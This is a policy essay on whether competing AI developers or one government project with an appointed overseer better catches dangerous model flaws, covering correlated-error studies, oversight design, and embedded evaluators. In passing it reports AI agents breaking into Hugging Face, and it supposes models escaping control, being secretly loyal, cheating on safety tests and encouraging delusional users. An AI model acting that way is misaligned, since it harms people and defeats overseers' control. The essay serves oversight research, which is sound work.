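*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) has since measured shared errors directly, using multiple-choice questions to find how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs of models did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with an expected 13 percent.

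On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. On the second, the difference was about seven points. Models from different companies agreed so often that coming from the same company added little. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, which is a concern for frontier developers, whose models are the most accurate.

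Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree often even if they have nothing in common, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

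A score of zero means the models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. The scores rose with accuracy. The researchers studied only multiple-choice questions and acknowledged that models might behave differently when writing freely.

Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how much shared error these studies find depends on how they define independence. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and a model that errs has a 75 percent chance of choosing the most tempting one and a 12.5 percent chance of choosing each of the others. When two such models both err, they will choose the same wrong answer about 59 percent of the time even if their errors are independent, which is almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues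 found. The result also depends on which models and questions are studied. A wrong answer key would make good models appear to share mistakes, because they would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, dealt with part of this problem by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and still found more shared errors than chance would explain. They also measured how differently the models write by compressing pairs of their answers to unrelated questions. Texts with many patterns in common take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The score for shared errors, on which zero means chance, was 0.167 for the pairs of models with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the pairs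 with the most different patterns.

This suggests that a developer looking for a second opinion should choose a model that differs from its own, not just any model from another company. But the relationship was weak once the researchers controlled for meaning and ability, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. On six of the ten question sets, the result was too uncertain to rule out a correlation of zero.

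The baseline matters less for deciding whether to trust two checkers than for choosing a remedy. If both models miss a danger, it makes little difference to someone relying on them whether they share a defect or the danger was just hard to see. But replacing one of the models will not help much if the danger is hard for any model to see.

### One model or several

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison to the choice between one AI project and several. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs from different models raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting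 achieved less than 30 percent of the possible improvement.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an even smaller benefit from copies. Ten agents built on the same model made forecasts together. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ, then N forecasters are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.68, so the ten agents were worth about 1.4. As a group they were right 67.6 percent of the time, while a single agent working alone managed 70.2 percent.

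Models from different companies may also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But even excellent forecasters can make the same errors. If three of them each give an event a 90 percent chance and it does not happen, all three have made the same large error without having done anything wrong. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. The study is therefore much weaker evidence of shared blind spots than the work on multiple-choice questions and software.

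All these studies measure mistakes by models, and a company's researchers may notice dangers that its models miss. The results still matter for the companies' checks because developers now use models to test models, as Anthropic did in 2025. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One judge estimated that a smaller model from its own family was right 71 percent of the time and a rival's model 67 percent. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller model was actually right 41 percent of the time and the rival's model 51 percent.

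Claude's scores in the exchange could have had a similar bias, although Goel and colleagues did not study Claude and their judges graded answers, not behavior. If so, it would probably have favored Anthropic's models, which makes Anthropic's praise for o3 more credible. Such a bias would also mean that a single project whose models graded one another would need to check those grades carefully against human judgment.

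### The case against relying on competitors

Competition may cause some of the errors that competitors then find. A developer that spends another month on tests gives its rivals a month to win its customers. The developer bears most of the loss from the delay, while much of the harm from a dangerous model falls on the public, so the developer has a reason to stop testing too early. The effect on testing time is hard to measure because nobody can observe how long the same company would have tested without rivals.

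Competition also gives companies reasons to withhold findings, which prevents other developers from replicating them. A company can lose customers by disclosing a fault or help a rival by publishing a safety method. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that a significant part of the research on testing for misalignment takes place inside companies, which either do not publish it or publish it after long delays.

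Rivals that test each other may choose to be lenient, since each can embarrass the other. Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged their results before publishing them, which was a sensible way to avoid misunderstandings but also let each company object. Neither was obliged to fix what the other found. Still, both published unflattering results about their own models. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Opus 4 was one of the two models most prone to encouraging delusional users.

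If one government project did all the work, it would still face pressure to hurry, as NASA did with the Shuttle even though it had no American competitor. Secrecy would also continue, as the Department of Energy's treatment of the Board shows. Competition among companies adds commercial reasons for haste and secrecy to the political ones.

A more basic weakness is that nobody pays a company to check its rivals. Anthropic's researchers spent their own time and computing power on tests that could help OpenAI improve a competing product. A company can expect some return, such as better tests or a reputation for safety, but most of the benefit goes to the rival and the public. Developers will therefore probably check one another less than would be worthwhile for everyone else.

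## Whether an appointed body could replace competing developers

A government that merged the frontier AI developers into one project would end the checks they now place on one another. Most people who have proposed or studied such a project have written much more about why a government might want one than about who would catch its mistakes.

### What the proposals say about internal checks

The best-known proposal is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge into a national effort, perhaps as a joint venture under defense contracts. He thought startups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should control a technology powerful enough to overthrow a government.

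In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner relied on existing checks, such as Congress, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders. He also suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because the Manhattan Project had been secret even from the Vice President. These checks restrain people who want to misuse the project, but they do little about a flaw nobody has noticed. He conceded that "scarcely any attention" had gone into how the checks would work.

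*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) expresses more concern about the checks. It warns that traditional checks "weren't designed for this" and calls for robust oversight, but it also calls for speed, on the grounds that Chinese developers are genuine contenders.

The most detailed design comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, who took no position on whether the government should centralize development. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.) The members of the project's board would be chosen much like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but Congress would make the project board's decisions binding. The project would need the board's approval before it trained a much larger model, used the model internally or gave it access to new systems. For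 each approval, the developers would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. A separate team would audit the project's safety practices, and another would estimate the risk of catastrophe.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several. The research group tentatively concluded that centralizing would probably do harm, mainly by concentrating power, but it called its note rough and very uncertain. It thought a single project could have checks and balances, but that these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon.

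Some newer proposals involve more than one government. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects unfinished work on how desirable an international project would be, and its *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. An overseer of such a project could have several sponsors, and having several sponsors twice saved JASON. But the member governments would have to agree on who could see the models.

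### The case for an appointed body

An appointed body could look for faults before they did any harm. It could read a model's private reasoning, the training data and the results of failed experiments, which Anthropic couldn't do when it tested OpenAI's models in 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that some of the worst dangers could arise before release, for example if a model escaped control during training or if someone stole it while only the developer was using it. Competitors can't test a model at that stage if they don't know it exists.

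Members of an appointed body would work only on oversight and have no product to sell, so they would lack a company's commercial reasons to go easy on a rival or keep a safety method secret.

A single project could also set one limit for everyone. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A merged project would have no American competitor to use as an excuse for doing this, though it could still use competition from China.

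### The case against

An appointed body would probably have no frontier models of its own. A competitor builds its models by different methods, so it can show that a fault its rival considers unavoidable can be fixed. An overseer that only reads the project's results can doubt them but would struggle to produce better ones.

An appointed body would also need AI to get through the material. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The overseer of a single project might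 have to use that project's own models to check it, and those models could share the faults the overseer was looking for.

A second problem is that the project would employ nearly everyone who knew how to build a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting overseers from independent safety groups, since the project may have absorbed most of the companies' staff. These groups would be a good source at first, but their researchers learned much of what they know by testing several companies' models. After ten years with one project, most people with recent experience would have worked for it or hoped to. A researcher who lost an argument about safety could no longer leave for a competitor, as Jan Leike did in 2024.

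The project could also ignore an advisory panel's advice. A company that ignores a fault exposed by a rival may lose customers, but a panel cannot threaten the project with a similar loss. Competition has this advantage only for faults that customers can recognize and care about. A chatbot that flatters its users may lose some of them, but few customers would know if a model had learned to cheat on safety tests.

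Forethought warns that someone could train a model to be secretly loyal to one person or faction, and that with a single project, fewer independent experts would be able to expose it. An appointed body might handle this danger especially badly, because it would be weakest if that same person had also appointed the overseers.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how these advantages and disadvantages could balance. All its numbers are invented.

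Suppose a developer misses a particular dangerous flaw with probability p = 0.3. A share b = 0.4 of such misses comes from blind spots common to the whole field, so all developers miss those flaws together. Their other misses are independent. The chance that three developers all miss the flaw is about

bp + ((1 − b)p)³ = 0.12 + 0.18³ ≈ 0.126.

The chance that the first developer misses the flaw but at least one rival finds it is therefore 0.3 − 0.126 = 0.174. If the first developer acts on a rival's finding half the time, the flaw survives with probability 0.3 − 0.174/2 = 0.213.

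Now replace the rivals with an appointed body. It gets access to the relevant evidence with probability a = 0.8, detects the flaw with probability d = 0.6 if it has access, and persuades the project to act with probability u = 0.5. The flaw survives with probability

p(1 − adu) = 0.3 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.228.

| Arrangement | Chance that the flaw survives |
|---|---|
| One developer with no outside check | 0.300 |
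| Three competing developers | 0.213 |
| Appointed body | 0.228 |
| Appointed body with access of 0.3 | 0.273 |
| Appointed body with uptake of 0.9 | 0.170 |
| Appointed body with access of 0.3 and uptake of 0.9 | 0.251 |

With these numbers, competition does slightly better than the appointed body, but the body does better once uptake passes about 0.6. Access, detection and uptake are multiplied, so a high value for one cannot make up for a very low value for another. For example, a body with good access that the project obeys half the time does better than one that the project almost always obeys but that sees only 30 percent of what it needs.

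Shared blind spots limit what competitors can catch. Even if developers acted on everything their rivals found, the flaw would survive with probability 0.126, almost entirely because of the common misses. If b were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the flaw would survive three competitors with probability 0.270. Studies of models' answers have found that different models often make the same mistakes, but nobody has measured b for the dangers that matter here.

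The comparison makes optimistic assumptions about both the rivals and the appointed body. It assumes that rivals can examine a model as well as its developer can. If each rival had only a 50 percent chance of seeing the relevant part, the flaw would survive with probability 0.241, and the appointed body would do better. But if the body has the same blind spots as the developers, it can find at most 60 percent of the flaws they miss, so to reach a detection rate of 0.6 it would have to find every missed flaw outside those blind spots.

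The model also treats p as fixed, but competition probably makes developers hurry, which could raise p. If merging the developers reduced p from 0.3 to 0.28, the appointed body would do as well as the three competitors. But a rushed national project could just as easily increase p.

The model also leaves out when someone finds the flaw, how much damage it could do and how many false alarms a checker raises. It follows only one flaw in one product. Three companies would release three products with different flaws, while a flaw in a single project's AI model could affect every user at once. The model also treats access and uptake as independent, but they may fall together, since a department that dislikes a body's advice can stop sending it documents.

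### Computing power and researchers of its own

The historical cases suggest which remedies would improve these numbers. The simplest is to give the body enough staff and equipment to repeat the project's work, which would raise detection. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could not do this, while NASA's software checkers in Fairmont have their own testing laboratory.

For AI, this would mean reserving computing power for the body that the project's managers could not take back when they were in a hurry. The body would also need models that differed from the project's. The government could at least preserve the models that the separate companies had built before the merger. These older models would soon be less capable than the new ones, but they would come from different developers and would have had no part in the new models' training.

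Independent oversight is expensive and an easy target for budget cuts, as NASA's 2025 proposal for the Fairmont program showed. An AI oversight body would therefore need its own appropriation, and placing some of its computers and staff in the districts of influential members of Congress would help protect its funding.

### A duty to reply

If the project had to respond to advice, it could not silently ignore it, but the Board's experience suggests that the project might accept the advice and then take years to act.

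The Board's timetable would also be much too slow. The Secretary's deadlines for commenting, replying and writing a plan add up to 165 days, long enough for an AI project to train and deploy a new model.

A better rule would set a short deadline for answering findings and delay the project, rather than the overseer, if the project missed it. For instance, if the project did not answer a serious finding within two weeks, it would have to suspend the work that the finding concerned.

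### Stop authority

Giving the body the power to halt work would be the most direct way to get its findings acted on, but that power helps only if the body has found the fault. NASA's safety panel, for example, had not found the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Thiokol's engineers did object to that launch. This is a good argument for a different proposal by Hastings-Woodhouse, who would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. More senior people would have to approve a longer pause, and the board would have the final say. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any production worker can stop the line. Someone could use the power to sabotage the project, but ending each pause after an hour unless a superior extends it would limit the damage.

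Giving the body the power to stop the project could also make the project's managers more secretive, since they would have more to lose from showing it bad news. One solution is a rule like the Navy's, which bars certifying a submarine with missing records. If an AI project had to produce the evidence before it could proceed, withholding documents would only delay its own work.

The difficulty is deciding what evidence should be enough. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A president who had created the project to beat China might then replace the board or ask Congress to weaken its powers.

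### Two rival teams inside one project

A government could try to keep some competition by having two teams build separate models and test each other's. Nuclear weapons design offers a precedent. Two laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, have done this work since the 1950s, and each has experts who can challenge the other's designs. But Congress wanted JASON to review both laboratories' research on how plutonium ages, so it evidently did not consider their rivalry a sufficient check.

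In the illustrative model, if two teams inside one project shared as few blind spots as separate companies, the flaw would have a 0.226 probability of surviving, about the same as with the appointed body. But the teams would probably share data, computers and a director. If that raised the common share of misses from 0.4 to 0.7, the probability would rise to 0.259.

Rival teams are also vulnerable to budget cuts because they look like duplication, as NASA's paired engineering teams at Kennedy did in the 1990s. The opposite mistake is to protect a weak team just to keep two teams, as NASA did with Boeing's Starliner. Forethought adds that teams within one project might still race each other, so the government could get some of the haste of competition with less of the independence.

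### The President's power to remove members

All these remedies depend on members being able to give unwelcome advice without losing their jobs. President Trump's removal of the nuclear regulator Christopher Hanson in June 2025 showed that outspoken members can be fired. A year later, the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to protect such officials from dismissal.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. By statute, the President could remove her only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Court held that this limit was unconstitutional because the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v.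 Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned a 1935 precedent and that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies without cause.

On the same day, the Court upheld protection for Federal Reserve governors, citing the institution's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board would lack.

The ruling may not settle whether the President can remove members of a purely advisory body. The Court did not fully define executive power, and its examples were issuing rules for private parties, deciding cases and suing in federal court. A panel that only inspects a government project and reports on it does none of these things. But a board that could order the project to stop would be directing part of the executive branch, so the Court would probably let the President remove its members. Congress may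 therefore be unable to give overseers both the power to stop a project and protection from removal.

Congress could still influence who served by requiring Senate confirmation. The Congressional Research Service also mentions rules that allow an agency to act only with a minimum number of members or by a supermajority. The effect of a quorum rule depends on whether vacancies help or hinder the project being overseen. Vacancies on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board make things easier for the department it oversees. But if an AI project needed a full board's approval to train its next model, vacancies would stop the project. The President would then have a strong reason to fill them, though he could choose friends unless the Senate objected.

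Congress could instead put the overseer in the legislative branch, like the GAO, whose head the President cannot fire. The overseer could investigate and publish, but it probably could not halt the project, because a 1986 Supreme Court decision bars officials whom Congress can remove from carrying out the laws. Congress would also have to ensure that the overseer's investigators got clearances, which the executive branch grants.

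The staff might also be vulnerable to removal. *Slaughter* left open whether the President can directly remove lower-ranking officers and how the decision affects civil service protections. The Board's engineers have kept working while it has lacked a quorum, but a ruling that made such staff easier to dismiss could eliminate that remaining check.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

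By December 2026, the closest equivalents to an appointed body were small groups of outsiders inside two AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

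These terms compare well with those of the government bodies. METR has more access than the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel is entitled to, and more freedom to publish than JASON. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. An important difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

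METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that METR thought a survey of how people used the model was too small and too crude to show much about the overall risk. The review is good evidence that METR can find problems in Anthropic's work and will say so openly, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic then changed what it did.

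Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish. Anthropic will pay Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter. METR avoids part of the problem by refusing payment for its evaluations, but METR's *Featured Research* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and credit for using them, so a developer could still punish it by withdrawing that access.

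On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and how to resolve disputes. The assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished models where their work requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

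Critics said this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Apollo's researchers may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge.

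The limits on conversation matter more because of an earlier dispute. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denied. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The Board had found a similar reluctance to speak at Hanford, and it took years to address.

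These arrangements also provide some evidence in favor of competition. OpenAI made its promise in response to Anthropic's, and critics could point to that promise when OpenAI's terms turned out to be narrower. A single project would have no second developer offering its own overseers better terms.

Evaluators inside a company are still limited by what their tests can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model would behave in other situations (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An appointed body would have the same difficulty, however well the law protected it.

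### Auditors, government testers and state laws

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House accord on September 29. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of checks: controls on the models, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of each company's board to review the audits and enforce fixes. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. In early December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and aim to have the committees meet by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

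The layers are sensible, but each company picks its own auditor, and the accord leaves the final decision to directors who owe duties to shareholders. A government project would have no shareholders, so its equivalent committee would presumably answer to a department or the President.

Government testers have no commercial interest in the result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute both test frontier models, but they need developers' cooperation to see unreleased ones. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Jay Clayton, who heads the administration's Super Intelligence Force, has said the group is considering whether to make companies report incidents (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls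 New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). If the government built the models itself, the American center would be testing its own administration's work.

Unlike the accord, the audit laws of Illinois and California do not let companies withdraw. But states generally cannot regulate the federal government's operations without its consent, so these laws would probably lose most of their force over a federal project.

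Other outside pressure would weaken for similar reasons. In November, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. The FTC is investigating several AI companies and expects to compel testimony and documents. A state would find it much harder to sue a federal project, and the FTC polices businesses, not government departments. Merging the developers would remove several checks besides competition, and an appointed body would have to make up for those too.
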